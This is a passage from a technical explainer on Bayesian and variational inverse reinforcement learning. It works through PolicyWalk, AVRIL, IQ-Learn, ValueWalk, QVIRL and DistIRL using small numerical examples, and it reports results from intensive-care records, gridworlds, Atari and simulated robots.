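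In one experiment on what the code should represent, they let the errors of the reward and value networks help train the encoder, and the codes collapsed in four of five runs. During a collapse, the reward network couldn't distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and total successes fell by more than half. An encoder trained only to predict the robot's observations gave the reward network a more stable basis.

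The networks also helped with a related task. A robot that had learned to push a block one way could push it the other way with 90% success after 20 minutes, whereas a robot starting from scratch took 50 minutes to reach 88%. But by the last saved version, the robot that started from scratch did better, with 80% success against 64%.

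## How can an encoder infer the reward that explains an expert's actions?

An encoder can learn what an expert wants only if its training depends on how well the inferred reward explains the expert's actions. Bayesian IRL models this relationship with the reward function as the latent variable and the actions as the data. The encoder is then trained to approximate the posterior over rewards.

### Bayesian IRL

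Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior over reward functions. If nothing is known about the rewards, they suggest a uniform distribution over a fixed range. If most states probably have little reward, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on zero is more suitable. For planning problems, where only a few goal states matter, they propose a distribution that peaks at both ends of the range.

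The likelihood assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert whose policy does not change over time. The actions are then independent once the reward is given, so their probabilities multiply:

```
P(a | s, R)           = exp( β Q*(s, a; R) ) / Σ_b exp( β Q*(s, b; R) )

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × product of P(a | s, R) over all records
```

The first section applied this to the two-state example with two candidate rewards and β = 2. The full calculation is:

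```
                              B pays 1    A pays 1
prior                         0.5         0.5
Q*(A, switch)                 1           1.5
Q*(A, stay)                   0.5         2
P(switch | A)                 0.731       0.269
posterior, one switch         0.731       0.269
posterior, three switches     0.953       0.047
```

The three switches must come from separate episodes that start in A. In one continuous record, the expert would have to return from B to A between switches, and each return is evidence that A is rewarded. Each return exactly cancels the evidence from one switch out of A, so the sequence A, B, A, B leaves the posterior at 0.731.

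The denominator of the likelihood depends on the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior absorbs it into a constant. Without the denominator, a single switch out of A has weight e^(2×1) = 7.4 if B gives the reward and e^(2×1.5) = 20.1 if A does, and the probability that B gives the reward falls to 0.269. Every Q-value in A is higher when A gives the reward, so just seeing the expert in A would count as evidence that A gives it. Later papers, including Chan and van der Schaar's, divide by the sum over actions.

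The full probability of a record also includes the probabilities of the starting state and of each transition. These are the same for every reward, so they cancel from the posterior, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Calculating Q* still requires the transition probabilities, but CWAE-IRL's reconstruction term consists of the part that cancels.

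### Sampling from the posterior

With more than a handful of candidates, it is impractical to list them all. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, instead wanders through a grid of possible reward vectors:

```
start at a random reward vector R and find its optimal policy
repeat
    pick a neighbouring vector R'
    compute the current policy's Q-values under R'
    if another action is now better somewhere, update the policy
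    move to R' with probability min( 1, posterior(R') / posterior(R) )
```

In the long run, the share of time the walk spends at each reward vector equals that vector's posterior probability. After three switches out of A, a walk between the two candidates accepts 5% of proposed moves from "B pays" to "A pays" and all proposed moves in the other direction, so it spends 95.3% of its time at "B pays".

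PolicyWalk still has to solve a forward problem for each new reward, but it saves computation by starting from the previous policy, since neighbouring rewards usually have similar optimal policies. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior over a small enough range of rewards, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof does not cover continuous states. If a neural network has to learn the Q-values, one forward solution can take hours, and Chan and van der Schaar estimate that sampling would need thousands of these solutions. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a sampler whose steps need much less computation and which also handles continuous states.

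Someone who only needs a good policy can use the average of the sampled rewards. For any fixed policy, value is linear in the rewards, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the highest expected value over the posterior. After one switch out of A, the mean reward is 0.269 in A and 0.731 in B, and the best policy is to switch in A and stay in B.

Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's algorithm on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two imperfect experts, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards and led to better policies. Ng and Russell's method is a special case of the Bayesian one, because it returns the single most probable reward for a perfect expert under a Laplace prior.

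### From the ELBO to AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar replace sampling with an encoder in their method, approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL). The derivation starts from the ELBO, with the reward function R as the latent variable:

```
ELBO = E_q[ Σ log P(a | s, R) ]  −  KL( q(R) || P(R) )
```

The encoder takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian distribution over the reward for that input. A single reward function has to explain all the demonstrations, whereas an ordinary VAE infers a separate latent code for each data point.

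The difficulty is in the first term. To evaluate it, we would have to sample a reward function and find its Q-values. To train the encoder, we would also have to differentiate through the entire forward solution to find how those Q-values change with the reward, which Chan and van der Schaar consider impractical.

They train one Q-network alongside the encoder instead. By the Bellman equation, the reward for a step is the difference between its Q-value and the discounted Q-value of the next step. Any Q-network therefore implies a reward for every record:

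```
implied reward = Q(s, a) − γ Q(s', a')
```

Here a' is the expert's next action, so each record now has four parts, (s, a, s', a'). Since the formula uses the action that the expert actually took, the Q-values are those of the expert's own policy, whereas Ramachandran and Amir use Q*. The constraint in AVRIL is that the implied reward must be sufficiently probable under the encoder's distribution. Turning the constraint into a term with weight λ gives the final objective, which training maximises:

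```
Σ over records of
      log[ exp( β Q(s, a) ) / Σ_b exp( β Q(s, b) ) ]       action term
    − KL( q(R(s, a)) || p(R(s, a)) )                       prior term
    + λ log q( Q(s, a) − γ Q(s', a') )                     link term
```

Suppose the two-state expert switches from A to B and then stays there, and the Q-network has learned the values in the first section. The implied reward for the switch is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. If the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and λ is 0.75, the record contributes:

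```
              encoder mean 0    encoder mean 1
action term       −0.313            −0.313
prior term        −0.318            −0.818
link term         −0.169            −1.669
total             −0.801            −2.801
```

The wrong mean lowers the total by 2, and three quarters of that drop comes from the link term. The action term is the same in both columns because it does not contain the encoder's output.

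AVRIL's Q-network receives only the state, whereas a true VAE decoder would convert a sampled reward into action probabilities. *X-KD* (2026), a paper on training language models that builds on AVRIL, points out that the likelihood is therefore not conditioned on the reward, as the ELBO requires, and that the link term makes up for this indirectly. All the evidence about the expert's preferences reaches the encoder through the link term. If λ were 0, the Q-network would become an ordinary clone of the expert, and the encoder would output the prior for every state, as CWAE-IRL's does when it collapses.

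Chan and van der Schaar themselves call it "theoretically suspect" to train one Q-function for a whole distribution of rewards. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which adapts AVRIL to language models, adds that Q-learning normally assumes a fixed reward. Here, the reward keeps changing as the Q-network learns.

The weight λ also affects the encoder's uncertainty estimate, σ. If the implied reward for a state-action pair is 0 in every record, the objective is highest at σ² = 1 − λ when λ is below 1, and σ shrinks towards zero when λ is 1 or more. The number of records does not affect this result, although more evidence should reduce uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues found AVRIL's posteriors overconfident in practice.

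### What the next state contributes

The next state s' appears only in the link term, where it determines which Q-value to subtract. The objective does not require predicting s'. AVRIL uses the recorded next state in place of the transition probabilities, so it can learn from stored data without a model of the environment or new interaction.

The difference from CWAE-IRL is clearest when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose again that "switch" fails 20% of the time, and that the expert always switches in A and stays in B. The correct Q-values for these actions are 0.889 and 2, and the implied rewards for switching in A are:

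```
success:    0.889 − 0.5 × 2      = −0.111
slip:       0.889 − 0.5 × 0.889  =  0.444

average:    0.8 × (−0.111) + 0.2 × 0.444 = 0
```

The average is the true reward for a step in A. CWAE-IRL's code was useful to its decoder only if it recorded the slip, but AVRIL's encoder does not receive s', so it has to output the same distribution for both outcomes. Good and bad luck cancel in the mean, but the implied rewards still have a standard deviation of 0.22. The link term pushes the encoder to include this spread in σ, as if it were uncertainty about what the expert wants.

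### Why the prior pulls rewards towards zero

Different Q-networks can match the expert's actions equally well but imply different rewards, because adding the same number to all the Q-values in a state leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The encoder can satisfy the link term for any of these networks by outputting the reward that network implies, so the choice among these rewards depends on the prior term.

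Chan and van der Schaar prove a proposition about this choice. If the prior is standard normal and the encoder's mean equals the average implied reward, the KL term for each record becomes

```
½ ( Q(s, a) − γ Q(s', a') )²  +  a term that depends only on σ
```

with Q(s', a') averaged over what may happen next. Training therefore favours Q-networks that imply rewards close to zero. Chan and van der Schaar call this a sparsity regulariser, but a squared penalty usually makes all rewards smaller, whereas the absolute-value penalty in Ng and Russell's method sets most of them to exactly zero.

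The penalty can favour the wrong reward. In the original two-state example, suppose every action that leads to B has a reward of 0.25 and every action that leads to A has a reward of −0.25. The Q-values of the two actions still differ by 0.5 in each state, so this reward explains the expert's choices exactly as well as the true one. Its penalty is 0.03 per record, whereas the true reward's penalty averages 0.37, because the expert spends 73.1% of its time in B and each step there has a penalty of 0.5. The prior therefore favours the false reward. But that reward fails if someone changes where the actions lead, because switching in A would still give a reward of 0.25 even though it no longer leads to B.

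An encoder that receives only the state can't learn this solution because it can't assign different rewards to different actions. Chan and van der Schaar recommend state-only rewards for separating the expert's goal from the environment's dynamics, but note that action-dependent rewards may be easier to interpret in some tasks.

Even then, the penalty shrinks the difference between states. Suppose the encoder's mean for each state equals the implied reward. In a long record of the Boltzmann-rational expert, the best compromise between the action term and the penalty makes B worth only 0.52 more than A, instead of 1. The predicted rate of switching out of A falls from 73.1% to 62.8%. More data would not correct this, because the objective adds the penalty once per record. In exact Bayesian inference, the prior counts once, so its influence fades as data accumulates.

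### Results in intensive care

The main test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, with each patient's condition and treatment recorded at one-day intervals. In one task, the methods had to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. In the other, they also had to predict whether doctors would give antibiotics, which made four possible actions. Nobody knows the doctors' true reward function, so Chan and van der Schaar measured action matching, the share of decisions in held-out records that a method predicts correctly.

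| Method | Ventilator | Ventilator and antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.873 | 0.700 |
| Best other imitation method | 0.882 | 0.716 |
| AVRIL | 0.891 | 0.754 |
| New policy trained on AVRIL's reward | 0.875 | 0.718 |

AVRIL predicted 18 more decisions per thousand correctly than behaviour cloning on the first task and 54 more on the second. The improvement on the first task is less clear from the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the predicted probabilities rank patients. AVRIL scored 0.917, behaviour cloning 0.916 and the best other method 0.920. The comparison lacks a simple baseline, such as always predicting the most common treatment, so it is hard to judge how difficult the tasks were.

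The first three rows of the table measure policies. AVRIL's own predictions come from its Q-network, and training that network on the action term alone would be behaviour cloning. AVRIL's higher accuracy may therefore come from the penalty on implied rewards, which discourages overfitting whether or not the inferred reward is right.

The last row tests the reward more directly. Chan and van der Schaar treated AVRIL's inferred reward as the true one and trained a new Q-network on it, using only stored data. The resulting policy matched the doctors about as often as cloning did on the ventilator task and slightly more often on the other task. The reward therefore contains enough information to reproduce most of the doctors' behaviour. But the new policy faced the same kinds of patients and the same dynamics, so the test could not show whether the reward would remain valid if either changed.

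The inferred reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose sharply as blood oxygen fell below the average for intensive care. In a simpler version, where the reward was a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, blood pressure had the largest weight. Both results are medically plausible, but a model that had only learned when doctors use ventilators could also produce the first.

### Control tasks and a gridworld

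Chan and van der Schaar also tested AVRIL on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. Each method received between 1 and 15 expert trajectories, thinned to every fifth or twentieth step. AVRIL reached the expert's level on all three tasks, but sometimes needed more trajectories than methods designed only for imitation. These scores also come from the Q-network's policy.

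In a gridworld with a known reward, the reward AVRIL infers can be compared directly with the true one. The grid had 100 cells, with a reward of 1 in the bottom right corner and 0 everywhere else. The expert mostly travelled down the left side and then along the lower rows to the corner. AVRIL's mean reward, scaled so that its highest value is 1, was highest in the correct corner. Two other cells had false peaks of 0.8 and 0.5, and nearly all the rest were within 0.1 of zero.

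The correct zeros are weak evidence that the encoder inferred the reward. The prior's mean is also zero, so an encoder that ignored the demonstrations would be right in 99 of the 100 cells. Finding the reward in the corner is better evidence, although the expert also spent more time there than anywhere else.

The map of standard deviations helps in judging the false peaks. The standard deviation was close to zero along most of the expert's usual route and near its maximum in areas the expert rarely visited. At the larger false peak it was 0.8 of the maximum, which is a reason to doubt that estimate. But it was also 0.5 of the maximum in the goal corner, the most visited cell, so it did not depend only on the amount of data. Chan and van der Schaar report one such grid and no numerical error for the rewards.

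### Why matching actions is not enough

Matching the expert's actions perfectly would not show that AVRIL had found the right reward. Van der Laan and colleagues use the logarithm of a cloned policy as a reward, which reproduces the expert's action probabilities exactly but adds no information to the clone. A policy retrained on that reward under the same dynamics would also match the expert's actions.

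Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, reach a similar conclusion from an objective much like AVRIL's. They combine the likelihood of the actions with a penalty for violating the Bellman equation, and assume that the reward of one reference action is already known. The likelihood alone is enough for imitation, but recovering the reward also requires the Bellman equation and the known reference. Solving the IRL problem therefore also solves the imitation problem, but a policy that imitates well may come with the wrong reward, partly because equivalent rewards can explain the same actions.

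Missing information can also mislead IRL, particularly with medical records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two treatments, one best for patients with low blood pressure and the other for everyone else. Doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the database omits the measurement. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure, standard IRL may infer a reward that favors the second treatment for everyone and treats 25% of the doctors' decisions as mistakes. Always predicting the second treatment would match 75% of the decisions, but following the inferred reward would give every patient with low blood pressure the wrong treatment.

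Benac and colleagues use a latent variable to estimate how much information might be missing. They fit one reward function to all patients, freeze it, and then look for the smallest patient-specific adjustments to the reward that make the recorded decisions look nearly optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the doctors may have relied on something the database lacks. This interpretation assumes that the doctors chose well, since mistakes would require adjustments too.

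## Can the inferred uncertainty about the reward be trusted?

A posterior over rewards is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true reward about 90% of the time. AVRIL's encoder outputs a standard deviation for each reward, but this depends more on the weight λ than on the number of demonstrations. AVRIL also learns only one set of Q-values, which ignores any uncertainty about them. Later methods represent that uncertainty and calculate the rewards from the Q-values, which takes much less computation than calculating Q-values from rewards.

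### From Q-values back to rewards

Moving one term of the Bellman equation to the other side gives the inverse Bellman equation:

```
R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) max_a' Q*(s', a')
```

In the two-state example, the best Q-value is 1 in A and 2 in B, so the rewards are:

```
R(A, switch) = 1   − 0.5 × 2 = 0
R(A, stay)   = 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0
R(B, stay)   = 2   − 0.5 × 2 = 1
R(B, switch) = 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1
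```

These are the true rewards, and each took one subtraction. The forward calculation is harder because Q* is on both sides of the Bellman equation. The usual method starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes at most seven rounds when γ = 0.5, but can take about 460 when γ = 0.99.

Every reward function has exactly one Q*, and every table of Q-values is the Q* of exactly one reward function, so a probability distribution over Q-values also defines a distribution over rewards.

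### Cascaded IRL and IQ-Learn

Researchers used the inverse Bellman equation before anyone applied it to uncertainty. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, split IRL into two ordinary learning problems. A classifier learns to score each action so that the expert's choice gets the highest score, and a regression then turns the scores into rewards. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* explains that choosing the action with the highest score has the same form as choosing the action with the highest Q-value, so one can put the scores into the inverse Bellman equation.

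Klein and colleagues prove that the expert's policy is nearly optimal for the resulting reward, but this doesn't make it the right reward. For example, if the classifier gives a score of 1 to switching in A and staying in B, and 0 to the other two actions, the inverse equation gives the expert's actions a reward of 0.5 each and the others −0.5. The expert's policy is optimal for this reward, but the reward is for the actions, not for being in B. In the rewired example, where "switch" leaves the agent where it is, an agent in A would keep choosing "switch" and never reach B.

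As with AVRIL's Q-values, adding the same number to every score in a state changes the rewards but not the predicted choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* deals with this by assuming some knowledge of the reward, such as its value for one action in each state. Its method, GenPQR, then estimates the policy, the Q-values and the reward in turn, with separate error bounds for the first two steps. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also trains a reward network on the difference between Q(s, a) and γV(s'), but sets the level of the Q-values using a terminal state, where the value is known to be zero.

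A single Q-function can also replace the separate reward and policy of maximum entropy IRL. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use the soft version of the inverse equation and maximise

```
E_expert[ r − r² / (4α) ]  −  (1 − γ) E[ V(s_0) ]

where  r = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s') ]   and   V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)
```

The first term favours high rewards for the expert's recorded steps. The second subtracts what the best learner would earn from the same reward, including its entropy bonus. The objective therefore favours rewards under which the expert does about as well as possible. Maximum entropy IRL needs an inner loop to find the best learner's policy, but here that policy is exp(Q − V). The squared penalty keeps the rewards finite and, like AVRIL's prior, pulls them towards zero.

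IQ-Learn returns one reward function, without any measure of uncertainty. With one demonstration per task, it scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid robot, close to the expert's 5,313, while the best of three other methods scored 645. On Hopper, the learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Correlation doesn't detect errors in the rewards' scale or average level, however, and the level matters on Hopper because an episode ends when the robot falls, so adding a positive constant to every step's reward makes staying upright more attractive. Garg and colleagues note that the learned rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they don't readily transfer to a new environment.

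### ValueWalk: sampling Q-values

PolicyWalk, the sampler of Ramachandran and Amir, proposes a reward function and has to find its Q-values before it can calculate the likelihood. ValueWalk, from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverses the order:

```
propose a table of Q-values
    likelihood:  use the Q-values to find the probability of the expert's actions
    rewards:     R = (I − γP) Q
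    prior:       p(R) × det(I − γP)
accept or reject the proposal
```

P is the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs, assuming that the agent takes the best action from the next state on. The determinant corrects for how the equation stretches or compresses the space between Q-values and rewards, because the prior is over rewards but the walk is over Q-values. In the two-state example, the determinant is 0.5 if the Q-values favour switching in A and staying in B, and 0.25 if they favour staying in both. Leaving it out made little difference to the samples.

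Every step is differentiable (with a soft maximum), so ValueWalk can follow the gradient of the posterior to proposals that are far away but still plausible. On small gridworlds, it produced the same posterior as PolicyWalk in much less time. The table shows seconds per effective sample, a measure that adjusts for the similarity of successive samples.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
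|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

One of these gridworlds had a goal worth 10 in a corner, where the episode ended, and a hazard worth −30 beside it. ValueWalk's posterior for the goal included mildly negative rewards. This is correct, because an expert may hurry to the end of an episode either to collect a reward or to escape even worse states. AVRIL's posteriors were about a quarter as wide as ValueWalk's in some states, and they gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal and the hazard.

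ValueWalk also works with continuous states. On three standard control tasks, it took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL, but it reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations.

### QVIRL: an encoder for Q-values

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues combined the two approaches in QVIRL (Q-based variational IRL), which approximates the posterior over Q-values with an encoder. For each state-action pair, the encoder outputs a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and an embedding e, which is a short vector. The embeddings determine how strongly two Q-values are correlated:

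```
covariance of Q_i and Q_j = σ_i σ_j k(e_i, e_j)
```

The kernel k is 1 when two embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. These outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over any set of Q-values.

The covariances matter because demonstrations provide evidence about differences between Q-values. Many switches out of A show that switching is better than staying, but not how good it is to be in A. Suppose both Q-values in A have a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is 0.98, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the value of A can be uncertain even when it is fairly certain that switching is better. With no correlation, the standard deviation of the difference would be 1.41.

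Each reward is also a difference between two terms, so its uncertainty depends on how they are correlated. If staying is known to be the best action in B, its reward is Q(B, stay) − 0.5 × Q(B, stay), or half the Q-value. A standard deviation of 1 for the Q-value then means 0.5 for the reward. Treating the two terms as independent would give 1.12 instead.

To calculate the likelihood, QVIRL has to average the Boltzmann formula over all the Q-values that the Gaussian allows. No exact formula exists for this average, so Bajgar and colleagues use an approximation:

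```
P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ_a' exp( −β (μ_a − μ_a') / √(1 + 3β²d²/π²) )
```

Here d is the standard deviation of the difference between the Q-values of a and a'. With β = 2 and means that differ by 0.5, the probability of switching out of A is 0.731 if d is 0, 0.726 if d is 0.2 and 0.632 if d is 1.41. If the expert keeps switching, training therefore tends to reduce d as well as widen the gap between the means.

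The inverse Bellman equation requires the best Q-value in the next state, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses a method that Clark published in 1961. For two variables, the exact mean of the maximum is

```
μ_1 Φ(ν) + μ_2 Φ(−ν) + d φ(ν),      with ν = (μ_1 − μ_2) / d
```

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and φ is its density. A similar formula gives the variance. QVIRL treats the result as a new Gaussian variable, compares it with the next action's Q-value, and continues until it has included all the actions.

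If the Q-values in B have means of 2 and 1.5 and d is 0.5, the mean of their maximum is 2.04. It is higher than 2 because switching might be the better action. Using the highest mean instead would give 2 and make the reward for staying in B slightly too high. Bajgar and colleagues found that this shortcut still works fairly well, and they recommend starting with it when implementing the method.

With the maximum approximated as a Gaussian, the reward is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables and so is Gaussian itself. The loss to minimise is then

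```
− Σ log P(a | s)  +  KL( q(R) || p(R) )
```

This loss differs slightly from a negative ELBO. The ELBO averages the logarithm of the action probability over Q-values, whereas QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average probability. QVIRL's term is never lower than the ELBO's, so it penalises uncertainty less, and the negated loss may exceed the log evidence. The loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates. In a gridworld, however, QVIRL's KL term covers all states and actions and counts only once, whereas AVRIL's counts once per record.

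### A test with known rewards

Bajgar and colleagues tested calibration on 100 random 64-state gridworlds. They drew each state's reward from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, which they also used as the prior. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 2 provided five demonstrations of at most five steps, so the methods observed at most 25 of the 64 states. All methods knew the transition probabilities. For reference, ValueWalk drew 5,000 samples from the posterior for each gridworld.

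The table shows the returns of policies that maximise the average reward under each posterior. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 100.

| Method | True reward in 90% interval | Expert's action probability in 90% interval | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −22.2 |

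QVIRL is well calibrated here, and its policies are almost as good as ValueWalk's. But 90% coverage doesn't show that a method has learned anything from the demonstrations. The true rewards were drawn from the prior, so an encoder that always output the prior would also have had 90% coverage.

The log density of the true reward is higher when a posterior is both accurate and narrow, so it distinguishes learning from calibration. It averaged −2.432 for ValueWalk and −2.437 for QVIRL. The prior alone scores about −2.52, so even the nearly exact posterior adds little information per state, as expected from 25 steps. The returns of over 70 show that this information was still useful for choosing actions. AVRIL's log density was −7.57, much worse than the prior's.

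If AVRIL's errors were Gaussian and its intervals all too narrow by the same factor, a coverage of 52.1% would mean that its standard deviations were less than half the correct size. They are too small because AVRIL uses a single Q-network. Many sets of Q-values could explain 25 steps, and each implies different rewards, but AVRIL fits only one set and ties the rewards to it. Its standard deviations therefore leave out the uncertainty about which set is right.

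They also depend heavily on λ, the weight that ties the rewards to the Q-network. In a gridworld with nine states, a λ of 0.1 left the posterior almost the same as the prior, while a λ of 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to below 0.001 in eight states. This collapse came at a lower λ than in the previous section's calculation, which had one link term for each prior term. The safe range therefore seems to vary with the problem and the implementation. Chan and van der Schaar don't explain how to choose λ. For the test on 100 gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk on ten other gridworlds, which is only possible for a user who has ValueWalk's samples.

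### Using the uncertainty

An agent can use a posterior over rewards to avoid risks that the demonstrations don't rule out. In a small example by Bajgar and colleagues, the learner knows the reward of every cell except one, which lies on a shortcut to the goal. The demonstration doesn't show whether the expert would enter that cell. With the mean reward, the shortcut has a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the agent takes the shortcut. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from the reward, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7 and it takes the detour.

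On the 100 gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues also trained cautious policies to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return in the worst 10% of cases under each method's posterior. They then used ValueWalk's samples to recalculate the policies' CVaR. QVIRL's cautious policy scored 49.7, hardly better than the 49.0 of its ordinary policy, and its true return was lower (66.9 instead of 70.8). ValueWalk's cautious policy had a CVaR of 62.1. QVIRL's 90% intervals may be about right, but its posterior seems less accurate at the extremes, which matter most for safety.

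Another use is active IRL, in which the learner chooses the state where the expert starts the next demonstration, ideally one where the demonstration would reveal a lot about the reward. An overconfident posterior makes this choice hard because few states seem informative. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried AVRIL for this purpose, found its uncertainty estimates unreliable, and used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead, rerunning the sampler from scratch after each new demonstration.

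On gridworlds, active learning with QVIRL was nearly as good as with ValueWalk over 30 queries, whereas with AVRIL it stopped improving after about ten. In Lunar Lander, which is too large for ValueWalk to serve as a reference, selecting queries with QVIRL led to much better results than selecting them at random.

QVIRL can also learn from raw pixels, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had demonstrated. The table shows the average scores on two Atari games after 20 demonstrations, and the log-likelihood of the expert's actions in new demonstrations.

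| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL plays about as well as IQ-Learn and is less often confidently wrong about the expert's next action. But both games normally have six actions, so guessing uniformly would give a log-likelihood of −1.79 per action. If the table's figures are averages per action, as their size suggests, every method, including QVIRL, did worse than that. Nobody has a reference posterior for these games, so the evidence that QVIRL is calibrated comes only from gridworlds.

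Outside gridworlds, QVIRL also loses some of its advantages. It can't calculate the KL term over all states, so it uses batches of transitions and a weight that the researcher has to choose, as with AVRIL's λ. The posterior is trained only where there are data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions from other sources, such as the learner's own attempts, because uncertainty is most useful where the expert never went. The Gaussian shape is another limitation, since the true posteriors over rewards were often skewed.

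QVIRL received the correct β in these tests, but real demonstrations don't come with a known β. Suppose we observe the two-state expert for a very long time and assume that β is 1 when it is really 2. We would infer that B is worth 2 more than A, instead of 1, to explain why the expert switches out of A 73.1% of the time. More demonstrations would narrow the interval around the wrong number. When Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL incorrect values of β, underestimating the expert's rationality slightly did less harm than overestimating it.

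### When the reward itself is random

So far, the reward for an action in a given state has been a fixed number that the observer doesn't know. More demonstrations reduce this kind of uncertainty. But the reward may also vary from one occasion to the next. Even an observer who knew everything about the expert would then need a distribution to describe the reward.

Suppose each step in B gives a reward of either 0 or 2, with equal probability, instead of always giving 1. The average is the same, so the Q-values are too, and a Boltzmann-rational expert behaves as before. QVIRL can learn only the average of such a reward. To learn how much the reward varies, we need an expert who responds to risk.

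*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) introduces DistIRL for such experts. A network outputs a distribution over the reward for each state and action, and sampling from it along a trajectory produces a distribution over returns (total discounted rewards). DistIRL compares the expert's returns with the learner's by first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold z, its probability of a return of z or less is no higher. Anyone who prefers higher returns then likes the dominating distribution at least as much as the other, whatever their attitude to risk.

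The reward network's loss measures how far the expert's returns are from dominating the learner's:

```
∫ max( 0, F_expert(z) − F_learner(z) ) dz
```

F(z) is the probability of a return of z or less. Suppose that, under the current reward estimate, the expert always gets 1 and the learner gets 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both average 1, so a method that matches only average returns can't distinguish them. But for z between 1 and 2, F(z) is 1 for the expert and 0.5 for the learner, so the loss is 0.5. If a change in the reward lowers the learner's better outcome from 2 to 1, the loss falls to 0.

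Training alternates between the reward network and the learner's policy. The policy maximises a measure of risk, usually the average of the worst 5% of returns, plus an entropy bonus. Wu and colleagues derive the reward network's objective from an ELBO, so it includes a KL penalty that pulls the learned distributions towards a prior. A learned distribution may therefore be wide either because the reward varies or because the demonstrations provide too little evidence to move it away from the prior.

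Wu and colleagues first tried DistIRL on a 25-cell grid with two goals, one with a reliable reward and one whose reward had a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. DistIRL found both goals and the higher variance of the unreliable one, whereas a Bayesian IRL method missed the variance. But the choices alone don't show that the reward varies. An expert indifferent to risk would also choose the first goal nine times out of ten if the second had a somewhat lower fixed reward. DistIRL can attribute the preference to variance because it assumes that the expert is risk-averse.

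They also applied it to recordings of mice moving freely without explicit reward. Earlier researchers had divided the movements into short units, such as grooming and sniffing, and measured dopamine in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from rewards. A simulated agent with dopamine as its reward had reproduced the mice's sequences of behaviour. Wu and colleagues treated each unit as a state and the choice of the next one as an action, and inferred the rewards from 159 sequences without using the dopamine measurements.

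The average inferred rewards correlated at about 0.3 with average dopamine levels, higher than for a model with fixed rewards. That correlation accounts for only 9% of the variation, but the model received no information about the brain. The best version used skewed distributions, which Wu and colleagues chose because dopamine signals were known to be asymmetric, so the match in shape comes partly from the model's design.

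The robot tests simulated three robots that faced occasional random penalties. The running robot, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step where it went too fast. Each method learned from ten demonstrations by risk-averse experts, without practising in the environment.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
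| Best other IRL method | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

DistIRL came close to the expert on all three robots. In a separate comparison on HalfCheetah, a version that replaced the dominance loss with one matching only average returns scored 0.22, on a scale where the worst version scored 0 and the full method scored 1.

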